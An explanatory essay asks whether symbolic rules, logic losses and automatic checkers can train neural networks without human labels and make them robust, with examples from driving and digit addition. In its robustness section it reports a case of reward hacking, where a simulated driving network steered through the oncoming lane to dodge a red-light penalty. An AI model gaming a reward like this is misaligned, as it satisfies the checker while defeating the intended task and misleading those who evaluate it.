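# Can symbolic components make learned AI systems robust enough to train without human labels?

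## Labels, symbolic components and robustness

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from data, with programs that follow explicit rules. Between the mid-1950s and the mid-1990s, most AI research relied on rules alone. Specialists wrote down what they knew about, say, diagnosing blood infections, and a program drew conclusions from it. Such systems were expensive to maintain and brittle outside the narrow field they were built for. Neural networks overtook them in the 2010s, but a network often needs a very large number of examples that people have labelled with the right answer.

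Some researchers think older tools such as rules, logic, search and formal checkers can guide a network's learning so that nobody has to label the examples, and that the trained system will still work reliably in conditions absent from its training. These are separate claims about labels and robustness. A system can satisfy either one without the other, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one as evidence for both.

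### How a network learns

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) uses the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. The input is a dashcam image, and the output is a decision to stop or go.

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The ordinary way to train one on this task starts with people marking thousands of dashcam images "stop" or "go". Each mark is a label, a person's annotation of the right output for one training example. The network turns an image into a probability that the car should stop, and a loss function expresses the gap between that probability and the label as a single number. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the labelled answer, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. The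 training program calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

The choice of loss depends on the type of output. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) train a model to output throttle and steering values, which can be wrong by a little or a lot. Their loss is the squared difference between the model's values and an expert's values in the same scene.

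Self-supervised learning takes the target from the data. The training program hides the next word of a text, or a patch of an image, and scores the network on how well it predicts the hidden part. This requires no human labels, although people wrote the text. Language models get most of their early training, called pretraining, this way.

In reinforcement learning, a network tries an action and receives a number, the reward. Training makes the better-rewarded actions more likely, so the network needs no correct outputs to copy. In self-play, a system generates its own games or problems and learns from the outcomes. For example, in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) place 32 simulated vehicles at a time on a patch of a digital map of Tartu, Estonia, and one network drives all the moving ones. They trained one of their networks on 630 years'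 worth of simulated driving, with no human driving included.

### Four places for a symbolic component

A symbolic component is a part of a system that applies stated rules to explicit symbols. Examples are logic programs, search procedures, code executors and proof checkers. A neuro-symbolic system combines a symbolic component with a neural network. For the car, the component can be a single line of logic: stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The camera delivers pixels rather than symbols, so the network has to recognise concepts, which are the intermediate symbols, such as "red light" or "the digit 4", that a rule takes as input.

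People could label the concepts in every image, but van Krieken (2024), in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems*, observes that this takes a large amount of labelled data when the problem is complex. To reduce the labelling, people usually supply only task labels, which give the final answer for the whole image, such as "stop", but not the reasons for it. Marconato and colleagues note that most systems of this family train on task labels alone. A claim that a system learns without labels may therefore mean only that it learns without concept labels.

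The survey *Informed Machine Learning* (2019) lists four places to add prior knowledge to a learning system: the training data, the model's structure, the learning algorithm, and a check on the trained model's output. For questions about labels, it is more useful to group symbolic components by what they do. A component can be a constraint in the loss, a generator of training examples, a checker that gives rewards, or a reasoner used only after training. Rules built into the model's structure belong with constraints in the loss, because Marconato and colleagues report that both have the same effect on a network trained to the optimum.

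A constraint in the loss penalises outputs that break a rule. The semantic loss, a standard constraint of this type, adds up the probabilities of all combinations of concepts that fit both the rule and the task label, and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. Suppose the rule is to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the network gives probability 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, treating the two as independent. The probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of "stop" is 0.92. If the label is "stop", the penalty is −log 0.92, or about 0.08. If the label is "go", the penalty is −log 0.08, or about 2.5, and training will push both probabilities down. The rule and the task label are enough to produce this correction, so no one has to annotate the image as free of red lights.

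But this feedback carries less information than a concept label. Van Krieken describes a network that reports a traffic light as both red and green. A rule against the combination penalizes this output but doesn't indicate whether the right answer is red, green or neither. The problem is worse without task labels, because the car's network could then report a red light and "stop" for every image without ever breaking the rule. Stewart and Ermon (2017), in *Label-Free Supervision of Neural Networks with Physics and Domain Knowledge*, trained networks on constraints without any labels, but in two of their three experiments they had to add terms to the loss to prevent the networks from giving the same answer for every input.

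A symbolic program can replace human labelers by generating training examples, without changing the loss. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran three rule-based driving planners in a simulator and recorded the paths the planners chose, along with the steps that led to each choice. They turned these records into 77,558 examples for fitting and testing a vision-language model, which they trained by ordinary supervised learning with the planners' outputs in place of human labels. To test whether the recorded steps mattered, they ran an ablation, training the model with and without them. With three cameras, 8.3% of the model's paths exceeded a set error threshold when it trained without the steps, compared with 6.4% when it trained with the detailed version of them. Both models learned from the planners' paths and were also scored against a planner's path, so the ablation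 shows that the steps help a network copy the planners, but not how well the planners drive.

A checker, which many papers call a verifier, is a program that automatically accepts or rejects an output. Dagda and colleagues use one to reward a driving model during training. They wrote parts of the UK Highway Code as logical rules on safe speed, following distance and priority for other road users. For each scene, the driving model produces a group of candidate actions, and a simple motion model projects where each would take the car. The checker scores every applicable rule +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if it does not. The reward also subtracts points for departing from the expert's action. Training favours candidates that score above their group's average. In the best of three variants, the share of rule checks passed on held-out simulated scenes rose from 92.9% to 97.6%.

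The checker relies on a second vision-language model, whose weights stay fixed, to list what is in the picture. If that model misses a pedestrian, the checker does not apply the priority rule and may accept a wrong action (a false positive). If the model lists a pedestrian who is not there, the checker may reject a right action (a false negative). The 97.6% figure came from the same kind of check, so it would not reveal either error. When an automatic checker runs a language model's code or verifies its proofs, and training rewards the outputs the checker accepts, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

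A reasoner used only after training corrects or blocks the finished network's outputs. If the car's network proposes "go" while also reporting a pedestrian, a rule layer overrides it. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, discuss a version called a shield and distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. Penalties and rewards permit trade-offs and guarantee nothing about future inputs, whereas an explicit layer can reject any output that breaks the specification. Even this guarantee depends on perception, because a rule about pedestrians has no effect when the network fails to detect them.

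A symbolic layer that corrects a trained network's outputs may be very useful, but it doesn't show that the network can be trained without labels. The network finished learning before the layer was applied, and it could have learned from a million labelled images. A symbolic component can affect the need for labels only if it changes what the network learns from. If engineers trained the network on the layer's corrections, for example, the layer would be generating training examples. Semantic loss, by contrast, applies a rule only during training, so the finished network can still break that rule.

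### What people still supply

Human input is everything people supply to training: labels, rules, problem statements, test suites, demonstrations and pretraining text. A system can train without labels and still need much of the rest. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes such a system. Its driving policy starts from random weights and never imitates a human driver's path, and its vision model trains on raw images without annotations for the task. But the simulated worlds come from recorded drives, and the policy's training goals come from where the recorded car later went. People wrote the reward, and the vision model learns by matching the internal features of existing vision models. If any of those models were trained on annotated images, the new model depends indirectly on human labels.

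| Training method | Labels or demonstrations as targets | Other human input |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised learning | A label for every example | The list of possible answers |
| Constraints alone, as in Stewart and Ermon | None | Equations or logical rules; extra terms against trivial answers |
| Generated examples, as in Gao and colleagues | None; planners supply the targets | Three rule-based planners, 520 driving scenarios, a pretrained model |
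| Rewards from traffic rules, as in Dagda and colleagues | Expert actions and reference explanations | Rules with numerical thresholds, two pretrained models |
| Self-play driving, as in Sisask and colleagues | None | A city map, a simulator, a reward with eight terms |
| RLVR on code or mathematics | None, unless the checker uses an answer key | Problem statements, test suites, pretraining text |

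Stewart and Ermon grant that designing a constraint is a form of supervision and can take a lot of time, but they argue that the effort does not grow in proportion to the data, as hand labelling does. Whether effort grows this way seems a better test than the number of labels. The Highway Code rules pass it because the same checks apply to any number of scenes. Test suites do less well because each new programming problem needs its own tests. A checker that compares answers with a key also needs one right answer per problem, and that answer is a task label if a person wrote it.

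A small amount of human input can also matter a lot. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that pure self-play can produce driving conventions incompatible with people's. They added 30 minutes of human demonstrations, 2,500 times less than comparable imitation methods use, and the resulting policies coordinated with recorded human driving that was not in their training data.

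### Robustness as a result and as a precondition

Robustness means keeping the intended behaviour under distribution shift, inputs chosen to cause failure, and strong optimisation against a checker. A system can be robust in one of these ways but not the others.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system trained in and those it meets in use. According to Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on one Saturday during a power cut in San Francisco. But the cars sometimes send a request for confirmation first, and they sent so many at once that a backlog formed and the delays added to the congestion. The cars had a way to handle a dark signal, but the number of dark signals was unusual.

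A repair also does not establish robustness. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) covers a federal query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that may pass school buses with flashing red lights. Any driver can state the rule against this, but most of the incidents came after Waymo said its software fix was complete. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, and the regulator has not yet determined the causes.

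Inputs chosen to cause failure are a separate danger. Someone with access to the car's network could search for a sticker pattern that makes it classify a red light as green. Such a pattern might never appear by chance, so a good record on ordinary roads is little evidence that the network would withstand it.

Strong optimisation against a checker puts pressure on it, because training favours whatever the checker will accept. In the simulator that Sisask and colleagues used, a car lost points for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line spanned only the lane entering the junction. The network learned to steer around the line through the oncoming lane. This is reward hacking, which means raising the training reward without doing the intended task better. The researchers reviewed 110 red-light violations by hand and attributed about 16% to this manoeuvre. Most of the others arose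 because the test simulator counted some late crossings as violations that the training penalty did not cover.

In all these examples, robustness is a result of training and is measured afterward. A system that trains without labels also needs robustness in order to learn, because it depends partly on signals it produces itself, and those must be reliable enough to learn from.

Abductive learning, one of the methods that Marconato and colleagues review, depends on the network's own concept predictions. The network first predicts which concepts are in an image. A logic program then finds the nearest set of concepts that would explain the task label, and the network trains on that set as though a person had labelled it. Suppose the label is "stop" but the network has predicted neither a red light nor a pedestrian. Changing either prediction to "yes" would explain the label, and the rule doesn't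 determine which one to change. The method therefore needs some measure of closeness, such as which concept the network rated likelier. If those ratings are mostly right, the corrections improve the network. If they wrongly favour red lights in scenes with pedestrians, each round of training reinforces the mistake, even though the car still stops correctly.

The semantic loss has the same tendency. With the probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 and the label "stop", a small rise in the red-light probability lowers the loss eight times as much as an equal rise in the pedestrian probability, regardless of what the picture shows. This can lead to a reasoning shortcut, in which the network assigns the wrong concepts but the rules still give the right final answers. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) illustrates the danger with an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an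 emergency. If its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, it may not stop for them.

The checker that Dagda and colleagues built is useful only to the extent that a pretrained model already interprets road scenes well. If a car trained this way proved robust, some of the credit might belong to the pretraining and the people whose data went into it. Removing the checker's rules would measure what they added, but not whether they could have helped at all with a weaker model.

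## The argument for symbolic guidance and the case against it

The argument for training with rules in place of labels has four premises:

1. A rule carries information that labels would otherwise supply.
2. A program can apply the rule to unlimited unlabelled examples.
3. Training a network to satisfy the rule produces the intended function.
4. That function holds outside the training conditions.

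Premises 1 to 3 are enough to replace labels. Robustness also requires premise 4, which does not follow from the others.

### What would test each premise

How much concept labelling a rule can replace depends on the task label. Suppose again that the car should stop if and only if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Each concept can be present or absent, which makes four combinations. If all four are equally likely, a person who labels both concepts provides two bits of information. With the task label "go", the rule excludes three of the four combinations, so the concept labels would add nothing. With the label "stop", the rule excludes only one combination, which provides about 0.4 bits. With no task label, the rule excludes none, because every combination is consistent with some decision.

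Researchers can test premise 1 by training a network with and without a rule on different numbers of labelled examples. Jiayuan Mao, for instance, says in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* that symbolic techniques cut the number of examples she needed for a visual reasoning task by 90%.

Premise 2 is true in the sense that reusing a rule takes almost no extra work. But an extra example is useful only if the rule evaluates it correctly. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, argue that a system can generate unlimited training data for itself if it has a trustworthy way to check that data. They think only formal proofs, running programs and games have checkers that are accurate, take little compute and stay accurate when a system is optimised against them. No such checker exists for dashcam images. A program that could reliably detect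 a red light in one would already do the job the engineers are training the network to do.

Reddy M and Karmakar also calculate how much an imperfect checker reduces the benefit of choosing among candidates. Suppose a system generates N candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest checker score. Let ρ be the correlation between the score and the true quality, with both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If the two follow a joint normal distribution, each candidate's true quality is ρ times its score plus random noise that averages zero. The noise still averages zero for the top-scoring candidate, so its expected quality is ρ times the expected top score. A checker with a correlation of 0.5 therefore provides half the benefit that a perfect checker would provide with the same candidates. For large N, an imperfect checker needs roughly N to the power 1/ρ² candidates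 to match a perfect checker with N candidates, or N⁴ when ρ is 0.5. This formula overstates the number needed when N is small.

In this model, more examples always help, even if the checker is poor, but in one of their experiments more examples eventually did harm. Four-step programs had to reproduce a hidden calculation, and a program's true quality was the share of eight test points it got right. One checker ran the programs, and the other was a simple statistical model that judged them by surface features, such as which steps appeared next to each other. With 2,048 candidates, the programs chosen by the first checker had an average quality of 0.83, while those chosen by the second averaged 0.10, down from a peak at about 512 candidates. In a larger version of the task, quality levelled off instead of falling. Premise 2 therefore needs evidence from working systems with sound checkers,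 and from experiments that deliberately make the checkers faulty.

Even supporters of symbolic guidance have doubts about premise 3. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) concede that a network may not obey a rule after training, even if the loss penalised violations. They also cite work on reasoning shortcuts. Because of these shortcuts, a test has to check the concepts behind the final answers. Mathematics can also help by establishing when a rule and a set of examples allow only one solution.

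An old experiment shows how premise 4 can fail even when a network fits its training examples perfectly. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) describes a small network that learned to copy binary numbers. All the training numbers were even, so the last digit was always 0. The network copied new even numbers correctly, but it turned 1111 into 1110, and adding more layers didn't help.

The correct output in this experiment was always the same as the input. Training with the rule "the output must equal the input" would therefore have produced the same loss as training with labels, and the same network. The rule would have removed the need for labels without making the network more robust.

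Rules do have an advantage here, because engineers could apply this one to odd numbers without paying anyone to label them. If the network trained on odd numbers too, nothing in its training data would lead it to ignore the last digit. Training without labels can therefore improve robustness by making it cheaper to cover more conditions. But somebody still has to think of those conditions and obtain examples. Only tests in conditions absent from training can show whether the learned function works beyond the conditions it was trained on.

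Marcus himself proposes including symbolic operations in the finished system. A rule such as "copy every digit" works for any number, including numbers absent from the training data. This is a good argument for robustness but not for training without labels, because the rule runs when the system is in use and need not affect what the network learns.

### What the advocates claim

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, is probably the best-known advocate of neuro-symbolic AI. His 2020 paper defines robust AI as intelligence that applies what it knows systematically and reliably across a wide range of problems, and transfers what it learns from one context to another. He proposes four steps towards it: hybrid architectures, large stores of abstract knowledge, tools for reasoning, and internal models that track people, objects and events. He considers hybrids necessary for robustness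 but not sufficient.

Marcus wants to combine symbolic operations with neural networks mainly because symbolic operations by themselves explain nothing about learning. He expects systems to learn most of their knowledge, but he wants them to start with built-in frameworks for time, space and causality because these would narrow the possibilities and speed up learning. The paper's claim is that systems would need less data, and it doesn't claim that rules can replace labels.

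His evidence for it includes convolution, a network design that applies the same small feature detector at every position in an image. In 1989 Yann LeCun found that a network with this structure built in recognised digits more accurately than a simpler one. Marcus comes closest to the stronger claim when he hopes that progress on his programme may make AI a "self-sufficient learner, like a bright school child". He also describes how his two young children worked out, without any labelled examples, whether an elephant would fit on a mat. Neither passage describes a training method.

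Much of the paper's evidence against pure neural networks is out of date because it relies heavily on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Asked how many frogs are on a log if there were six, two left and three joined, GPT-2 answered seventeen. Current models answer such questions easily. The copying experiment holds up better as an illustration because it isolates a reason for failure, but it used a much simpler kind of network than those in use now.

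Belle, a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh, and Marcus list six weaknesses of neural networks, including their need for large amounts of data and their poor performance when conditions change. They present neuro-symbolic AI as the most promising response, especially where data is scarce and experts have knowledge that the data doesn't reflect. They cite the experiments in which Stewart and Ermon trained networks without labels, but only as an example of putting knowledge into a loss function. Their own claims are that neuro-symbolic AI reasons better, makes expert knowledge easier to use and needs less data.

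They also argue that language models reason unreliably, citing studies from 2022 and 2025. Models have become far better at mathematics and programming since then, but this doesn't clearly count against neuro-symbolic AI, because much of the improvement came from training against automatic checkers. Reddy M and Karmakar observe that recent gains are concentrated in fields with sound checkers that take little compute to run.

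### Whether coding agents count

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus makes the bolder claim that Claude Code, a software-writing agent from the company Anthropic, owes its success to symbolic code, and that scaling is not the reason it is better. His evidence is the agent's leaked source code, which includes a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, where an if–then condition determines what the program does next. He calls this classical symbolic AI and says it vindicates what he has said for 25 years.

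The leak shows that the agent contains a lot of hand-written conditional code, but so does most software. Testing whether this code explains the agent's success would require an ablation that keeps the model and removes the code, or a trial that puts an older model inside the same program. Marcus reports neither. A reader commented below his post that GPT-3 already came with simple string matching to catch unwanted text. If so, symbolic code around a language model isn't new, and its presence alone can't explain why agents improved.

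Part of the dispute is about definitions. Belle and Marcus treat language models that use code interpreters as neuro-symbolic, but in a footnote they leave open whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. In 2020, Marcus proposed checking whether a system's parts correspond to variables, the values assigned to them, and operations on them. A Python interpreter and a spreadsheet both pass this test easily.

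A coding agent is a hybrid by that standard, but the component Marcus singles out is built around a model that has already been trained, so it has no bearing on whether training needs human labels. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) would be better evidence for the argument.

### The case against

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argues that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first, then stops helping, and finally holds progress back. His reason is that computation keeps getting cheaper, so the methods that can use more of it win. He gives the examples of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where researchers spent years building in what they knew before more general methods overtook them. If he is right, a symbolic rule may well save labels in an experiment today and be a handicap in a larger system ten years later. Testing this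 requires comparisons at several scales, to see whether the rule's advantage shrinks as systems grow.

Sutton warns against building in ideas about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries, which is close to the opposite of what Marcus recommends. But Sutton accepts that modern vision networks use convolution and certain kinds of invariance, and convolution is Marcus's favourite example of useful built-in knowledge. They seem to disagree about how much to build in, and neither has a principled way to decide where to stop.

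Sutton and Marcus also claim some of the same successes. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and search procedures are symbolic components. He credits deep search for a computer's 1997 victory over the world chess champion and says learning played little part. Scientific American's summary of his essay attributes the victory to large amounts of game data instead. In Go, he credits both search and self-play. Marcus classes the Go program AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combines neural networks with a search through a tree of moves.

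Sutton is therefore arguing against hand-written knowledge about a subject, and symbolic components differ a lot in how much of it they contain. The traffic rules that Dagda and colleagues wrote contain a lot. The rules of Go, or of a proof checker, are much shorter and stay the same however much computation the system uses. Reddy M and Karmakar even say that their proposal, which rewards a model for claims that later prove true, is consistent with the bitter lesson. Sutton's argument seems strong against a large rulebook for driving but weak against a proof checker.

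Scientific American reports that in 2025 Sutton still said that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". But he too wants AI to depend less on human data. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises a talk in which he described a shift towards systems that learn from their own interactions and observations. He could therefore accept the goal of training without human labels while rejecting hand-written rules as a way to reach it.

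Marcus replies that Sutton's examples come from closed domains such as games and speech recognition, whereas common sense has no fixed boundaries. This reply is weaker now than it was in 2020, because language models have since made great progress on open-ended tasks, largely through the general methods that Sutton favours.

LeCun's objection is more technical. Scientific American reported that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, considered neuro-symbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The usual difficulty is that an output either satisfies a logical rule or breaks it. A small change to the weights will almost never turn a broken rule into a satisfied one, so there is no signal during training for which way to adjust them.

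The semantic loss gets around this by using probabilities, which change smoothly, and reinforcement learning gets around it by using only the checker's result for each output. "Incompatible" is therefore too strong, but the workarounds can distort what a network learns. Some systems use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1, and one common version gives "A or B" the larger of A's and B's values. If the car's network gives 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian, "red light or pedestrian" gets 0.9. Training can raise this number only by raising the value for the red light, even if the picture shows a pedestrian and no light. Belle and Marcus acknowledge that the choice between fuzzy and probabilistic logic can affect what the network learns.

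In January 2026 LeCun joined a company that works on reasoning and world models, which are internal models of how the world behaves. Marcus calls this a complete reversal in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, though he says only that the company "sounds like" a neuro-symbolic one. A world model can be entirely a neural network, so joining such a company is consistent with everything LeCun has said about symbols and learning. Only a statement from LeCun himself would establish that he has changed his mind.

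Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the argument over which side is right is a distraction. "I'm a magpie," she told the magazine. "I'll do anything that makes my robots better." She finds that symbolic knowledge can help a system apply what it knows to a new situation, but makes the system less accurate in subjects where the rules have many exceptions. She thinks that turning common sense into mathematics is almost surely a bad idea. Her example is Cyc, a project that began in 1984 and has written down more than 25 million statements of common sense, such as "people love their children", which is not true of everyone. Her point limits premise 1, because a rule with many exceptions also supplies false information, and a program that applies it to a million unlabelled examples will repeat the same mistakes.

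### A survey of researchers

Many AI researchers expect symbolic methods to matter. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed 475 people, about 20% of them students. Slightly over 55% of those surveyed answered the questions on reasoning, one of which asked for "the minimal percentage of symbolic AI techniques required for reaching human-level reasoning". Of the participants who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or below.

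These percentages are hard to interpret because "half of the techniques" could mean half of the code, half of the computation or half of the ideas. Only 23.7% of participants thought that reasoning requires a formal system and solver. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% wanted half or more of the techniques to be symbolic without thinking that reasoning requires them.

RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* reports that 84% of respondents also thought neural networks alone would not be enough for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Respondents could believe this and still expect the missing part to be something other than symbols. These opinions date from early 2025 or before and concern what human-level AI will need. The question about symbolic techniques did not cover whether they could replace labels.

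## Experiments that replace labels with rules in perception

Much of the evidence that a rule can replace concept labels comes from one small task, adding two handwritten digits. The pictures come from MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each training example is a pair of pictures plus their sum, such as a picture of a 1, a picture of a 2 and the label "3". The network receives the sum as a task label but never receives labels for the digits, which are the concepts. It has to learn what a 1 looks like from the sums and a program that contains the rule of addition.

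### How a rule becomes a training signal

Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, introduced a programming language in which a logic program treats a neural network's outputs as the probabilities of facts. For each picture, the network gives a probability to every digit from 0 to 9. The program adds up the probabilities of all the pairs of digits that would explain the label:

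P(sum = s) = Σ p₁(a) × p₂(b), over all digits a and b with a + b = s

Here p₁(a) is the probability that the first picture shows the digit a, and p₂(b) is the probability that the second shows b. Suppose the label is 3. Early in training, the network might give the first picture probabilities of 0.6 for a 1, 0.3 for a 2 and 0.1 for a 7, and the second picture 0.2 for a 1, 0.5 for a 2 and 0.3 for a 3. The pair "1 and 2" then has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and "2 and 1" has 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The pairs "0 and 3" and "3 and 0" have probability zero, because the network gives the first picture zero probability of being a 0 or a 3. The total is 0.36, so the loss is −log 0.36, or about 1.02.

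Training lowers the loss by raising this total. The pair "1 and 2" accounts for 83% of it and "2 and 1" for the other 17%. The network changes as it would if a person had labelled the first picture "83% a 1, 17% a 2". The probability of a 1 rises from 0.6, and the probabilities of a 2 and a 7 fall. The rule thus converts a label for the sum into provisional labels for the digits.

Provisional labels can be wrong, but some sums determine both digits. A sum of 0 means that both digits are 0, and once the network recognises 0s, a sum of 1 identifies the 1s. If all digits are equally common, labels for both digits would carry 6.6 bits of information. The sum supplies about 4.0 of those bits on average, a much larger share than the label "stop" supplied in the traffic example.

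DeepProbLog applies the same calculation to any logic program by compiling it into a circuit of additions and multiplications. The circuit also shows how much each network output affects the total, which is enough for ordinary training. Compiling can be slow, however. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer account of the same system, reports that it took 0.01 seconds per example for addition but 1.3 seconds for a simplified poker game.

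The semantic loss uses the same kind of sum. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define it, up to a constant factor, as:

L(α, p) = −log Σ ∏ pᵢ ∏ (1 − pⱼ)

The symbol α stands for the rule, and the sum covers every assignment of true and false that satisfies it. Within each assignment, the first product covers the concepts that are true and the second covers those that are false. Xu and colleagues prove that no other formula meets a short list of reasonable requirements. Under those requirements, logically equivalent ways of writing a rule must give the same loss.

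Fuzzy logic, by contrast, can give different values to statements that mean the same thing. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (Dickens, Pryor and colleagues, 2024) describes how this logic is used in Logic Tensor Networks, where the network's outputs set truth values and fuzzy versions of the logical operations combine them into an overall level of satisfaction. If "and" means multiplication, a statement with truth value 0.5 falls to 0.25 when it is joined to itself with "and", although its meaning is unchanged. When Xu and colleagues wrote the rule "exactly one class is right" in a related fuzzy system, one wording gave the value 1 for every output and another stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave the network anything useful to learn from.

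Abductive learning would keep only the likeliest pair, "1 and 2", and discard the 17% for the alternative. Cunnington, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data*, warn that the network's probabilities are nearly equal early in training, so the selection is close to a guess and the network can get stuck on a bad choice. Their system trains on all consistent explanations. After learning from sums of two to five digits, it recognised 98.4% of single digits, compared with 95.3% for Meta_Abd, an abductive system. The two systems also learn their rules differently, so the choice of explanation may not account for the whole gap.

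### Physical laws and no labels

Stewart and Ermon removed the task labels as well. They filmed 65 throws of an object with a laptop webcam, which gave 602 frames, and trained a network to output the object's height in each frame. Gravity is known, so the heights over time must lie on a parabola of known curvature. For every five consecutive frames, the training program fits the best such parabola to the network's outputs, and the loss is the distance between the outputs and the curve. A network that outputs the same height every time does badly, because a flat line has the wrong curvature. On new frames, the outputs had a correlation of 0.90 with heights the researchers measured by hand, compared with 0.945 for a network trained on labels.

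Tracking a person walking at constant speed was harder, because a constant output satisfies that rule perfectly. The network always converged to a constant output until the researchers added a reward for varied positions and a penalty for positions outside a fixed range. It then reached a correlation of 0.95, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on labels. This doesn't show that the rule is better than labels, because there were only 11 clips and the labelled network had overfitted them. The test frames came from the second halves of the same clips, and the researchers rescaled the outputs separately for each clip before measuring the correlation.

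Their last experiment used pictures of video game characters and the rule that Mario appears whenever Peach does. Two networks learned to detect the two characters correctly in all 128 test images, but the researchers had to supply more than the rule. They added three extra loss terms, and learning failed if they removed any of them. They also had to make each network base its answer on one small region of the picture.

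Addition has the same problem without task labels. In one DeepProbLog experiment, a third picture replaced the written sum, so the training data contained no labels. The network learned to output 0 for every picture, which satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0. Adding a term that rewarded variety fixed this reliably at a weight of 8, sometimes at 4 and never at 2. The researchers could tell which weights worked because they had labelled digits to test on.

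Ren, Stewart and colleagues (2018) later extended the approach to human pose estimation, among other tasks, in *Learning with Weak Supervision from Physics and Data-Driven Constraints*, and reported high accuracy with few labels and in some cases none. Outside perception, *Physics-informed Convolutional Neural Networks for Temperature Field Prediction of Heat Source Layout* (2021) describes a network that predicts temperatures from the positions of heat sources. Trained only on a physical loss, it was about as accurate as one trained on 4,000 labelled examples. Equations of heat flow come much closer to determining the answer than a rule about walking speed does, so training with them requires less additional information.

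### A handful of labels

A weak rule can become useful with even a few labels. Xu and colleagues removed the labels from all but 100 MNIST images. Adding the rule that each image belongs to exactly one class raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%.

This rule doesn't favour any class. With three classes, a network that gives each of them one third satisfies it with probability 0.44. A network that gives 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 satisfies it with probability 0.82, whichever class gets the 0.9. Training on the rule therefore pushes the network towards confident outputs, and the labelled images guide which class it picks. But a training term that rewards confident outputs without using any logic reached 96.3%, so about nine-tenths of the improvement was available without a symbolic rule. The ladder network, which also uses no symbolic rule, reached 98.9%, slightly better than the rule.

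On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, training with the rule and 100 labels gave 86.7% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for the ladder network. On small colour photographs, the rule led until another method without rules beat it by 5%. When every image had a label, the rule made no real difference.

Dickens and colleagues used stronger rules. They trained a network on 600 MNIST images, only 30 of which had digit labels. Without rules, the network classified 75.4% of test digits correctly. It reached 96.8% with the addition rule and 96.5% with the rules of Sudoku, applied to puzzles made of digit images. The baseline network had already had self-supervised training on the unlabelled images, so access to those images alone doesn't explain the gain of more than 20 points.

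The Sudoku experiment reverses the usual arrangement by using a few concept labels and no task labels. A valid puzzle needs no task label, but the rules alone cannot teach the network the names of the digits, because a valid Sudoku stays valid if every 3 is swapped with every 7. The concept labels supply the names, and the rules let the network extend them to the other pictures.

Dickens and colleagues report the same outcome on two citation networks, where the task is to classify scientific papers by topic, but the gains there were much smaller, at 1.6 and 3.9 points with 5% of the labels. The rule here, that papers linked by a citation tend to share a topic, has many exceptions. The gains also shrank as the number of labels increased. With all the digit labels, the neural network did about as well without the rules as with them.

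They also trained a network to draw the path with the lowest total weight across a map. With 10% of the labels, adding a rule that paths must be connected raised the share of connected paths from 9% to 35%, but the share that also had the lowest weight rose only from 2.6% to 4.3%.

### Task labels without concept labels

Most neuro-symbolic systems still train on task labels. The 2019 DeepProbLog paper compares one such system on digit addition with an ordinary network that predicts the sum directly:

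| Training pairs | Ordinary network | Network with addition rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The ordinary network has to learn 100 digit combinations and their sums, while the network given the addition rule has to learn only ten digits, so the rule helps most when data is scarce. With 300 pairs, though, results varied by about 25 points from run to run. Only about three of those pairs would add up to 0, so whether training starts well may depend on chance.

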